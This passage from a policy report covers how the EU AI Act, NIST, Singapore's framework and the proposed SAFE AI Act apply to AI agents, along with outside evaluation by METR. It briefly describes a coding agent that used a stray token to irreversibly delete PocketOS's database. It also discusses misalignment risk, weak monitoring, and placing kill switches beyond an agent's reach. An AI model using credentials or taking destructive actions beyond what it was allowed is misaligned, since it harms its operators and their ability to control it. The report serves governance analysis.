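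Widening an agent's permissions can also change who is responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. A deployer that gives a high-risk agent powerful new tools could therefore become responsible for its risk management and incident reports, though whether a change is substantial is a matter of judgement.

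### Which agents the Act reaches

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes.

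The GitHub assistant, the invoice agent and a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database are therefore probably not high-risk, so the six articles would probably not have applied to the PocketOS incident even if they had all been in force. A general-purpose agent would probably be high-risk if a company used it to rank job applicants. If the vendor had clearly excluded that use, the company could take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose.

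Vendors of general-purpose agents may find it hard to stay outside the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft, an agent counts as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

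Splitting work among agents or adding a human approval step does not avoid a high-risk classification. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of that system. The law firm Arthur Cox says human involvement does not remove high-risk status because it does not change the system's purpose.

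The Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This may cover a research model that OpenAI tested internally and never intended to release, but would be harder to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a product. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have separate risk-management duties, which the Commission says extend to a model's autonomy and its use in agents.

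### The dates now in force

As of December 2026, Articles 9, 12, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as originally planned, and to systems covered by product-safety law from 2 August 2028.

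It is harder to tell when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and these two articles are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. By the same reasoning, they would also apply to the Annex III uses from that date.

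However, Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in one of the postponed sections. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so there is nothing to monitor or report. The Omnibus gives this argument some support by setting a deadline of 2 September 2027 for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, more than a year after the duty supposedly began. Still, the text of the timetable favours the earlier date, and a cautious provider would prepare to report now.

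Many existing agents will have longer to comply. Under the Omnibus, if a provider lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system into use before the cut-off date, it can keep supplying that type and model until it significantly changes the design. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model, which might well count as such a change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

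The Omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built on the provider's own model, which would include Claude Code and Codex. National authorities supervise systems built on another company's model, such as Cursor running Claude, and most companies that use any of these agents. An incident with one agent could therefore involve two regulators, one for the vendor and one for the customer.

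### Standards and proposals elsewhere

NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. A related NIST project is examining how existing methods for identifying and authorising users could apply to agents. NIST is not a regulator, and its work on agents is still at an early stage. In July, Bengio and colleagues said NIST was planning reports on securing multi-agent systems. According to OpenAI, a separate proposal for authenticating and authorising agents online was still an individual's draft in August, not an internet standard.

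Singapore has published more specific guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by its Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells organisations to limit each agent's tools and to define the points at which a person must approve an action. It lists four triggers:

- high-stakes decisions
- actions that nobody can reverse
- behaviour that is unusual for the agent
- limits set by the user

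A case study from the authority applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and recommends running the kill switch on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. The framework is used as guidance but is not legally enforceable. The framework's triggers would have caught the PocketOS deletion, which nobody could reverse by ordinary means at the time, but only if an enforcement point had applied them.

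In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The liability proposal would shift responsibility away from the deployer, where OpenAI's guide places it. One argument for this is that only the developer can train a model not to search for stray credentials. Another is that victims outside the deal never accepted the risk. The argument against is that deployers choose the credentials and the tasks, so they may take less care if someone else pays. Arguments on both sides apply to PocketOS, where the model used a stray token that the company had left within its reach. The proposal seems to fit the car-rental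 businesses better than PocketOS, which chose to use the agent.

Dividing the liability would require measuring each party's contribution. Bengio and colleagues say that methods for pricing agent failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage. In the meantime, a contract between vendor and customer can allocate losses between them, but it can't bind a third party such as Hugging Face.

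### Outside reviewers

Bengio and colleagues want third-party evaluators to check agents in realistic conditions before deployment. Evaluators can also examine a developer's claims about its own controls. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The assessment is weak support for giving the next model more authority, because a more capable model would undermine the main reason for the low risk estimate.

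The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring, one of the controls that should catch a misbehaving agent, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both have outside evaluators working inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

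OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on a sandbox's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the same facts may also embarrass the company. An evaluator can help by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusion. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases a model before the report appears.

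The evaluators are not fully independent either. Each company chose who would examine it and agreed on the terms, and METR works inside both companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.
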